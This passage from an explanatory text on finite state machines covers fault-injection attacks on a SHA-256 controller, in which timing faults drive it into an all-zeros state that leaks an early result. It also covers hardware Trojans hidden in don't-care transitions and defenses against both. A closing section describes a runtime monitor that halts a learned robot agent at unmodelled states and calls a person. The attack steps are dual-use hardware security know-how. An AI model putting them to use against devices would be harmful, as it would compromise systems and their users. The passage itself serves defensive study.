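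One common encoding gives each state its own bit, which uses seven of 128 patterns. In their example, the design software filled the don't-cares in a way that let the all-zeros pattern lead to "Valid". The attack takes advantage of a moment when one bit should switch off and another should switch on:

1. The attacker speeds up the clock, lowers the voltage or heats the chip.
2. The first bit switches off, but the second doesn't switch on in time, so the controller lands in the all-zeros state.
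3. The controller moves from there to "Valid" and releases a fingerprint before it has finished processing the message.

Simulating every possible input can't reveal this problem, because no normal sequence of inputs reaches the all-zeros state. Nahiyan and colleagues instead analyse the finished circuit, searching for every combination of state and input that leads to a given state.

Their other defenses change the design. One encoding gives each protected state its own bit and packs the ordinary states into the remaining bits. For the SHA-256 controller, this takes five bits and leaves 25 unused patterns instead of 121. Transitions between ordinary states never change the protected bits, so a timing fault can't switch them on. Encoding alone can't fix transitions that the design software adds later or stop an attacker with a precise laser, so they also add circuitry that allows entry to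 a protected state only from an authorized one.

Someone could also use don't-cares to hide malicious logic. Dunbar and Qu (2014), in *Designing Trusted Embedded Systems from Finite State Machines*, found that an attacker can insert a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious function, without adding significant overhead to the design. They propose a formal definition of trust for state machines and a design method based on it. Nahiyan and colleagues consider that method inadequate against fault attacks because it doesn't block unauthorized moves between protected states.

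A Trojan in a don't-care is hard to detect because the circuit still meets its specification, which leaves that entry undefined. *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* (Dai and Yavuz, 2021) presents a method that looks for don't-care transitions and any Trojans hidden in them. It first explores which states are reachable, and doesn't need a trusted copy of the circuit for comparison.

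### Stopping the agent at a blank

Adding a recovery transition to a descriptive model doesn't change the network, but engineers can put a monitor on the robot itself. The monitor looks up each pair of memory code and observation before the robot acts. If the cell is blank, the monitor stops the robot and calls a person.

This settles the third property in the robot example. With the monitor running, the robot stops at the first obstacle it meets, whatever the network would have done, because (A,x) leads to D and (B,x) triggers the monitor.

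In the earlier example, the monitor would interrupt 4 percent of episodes, and the failure rate would be 1 percent if stopping were always safe. Stopping is often unsafe, however. For example, a drone that cuts its motors will fall. The monitor also needs the same distance check as the tests, to catch unfamiliar memory vectors that the encoder has given an existing code.
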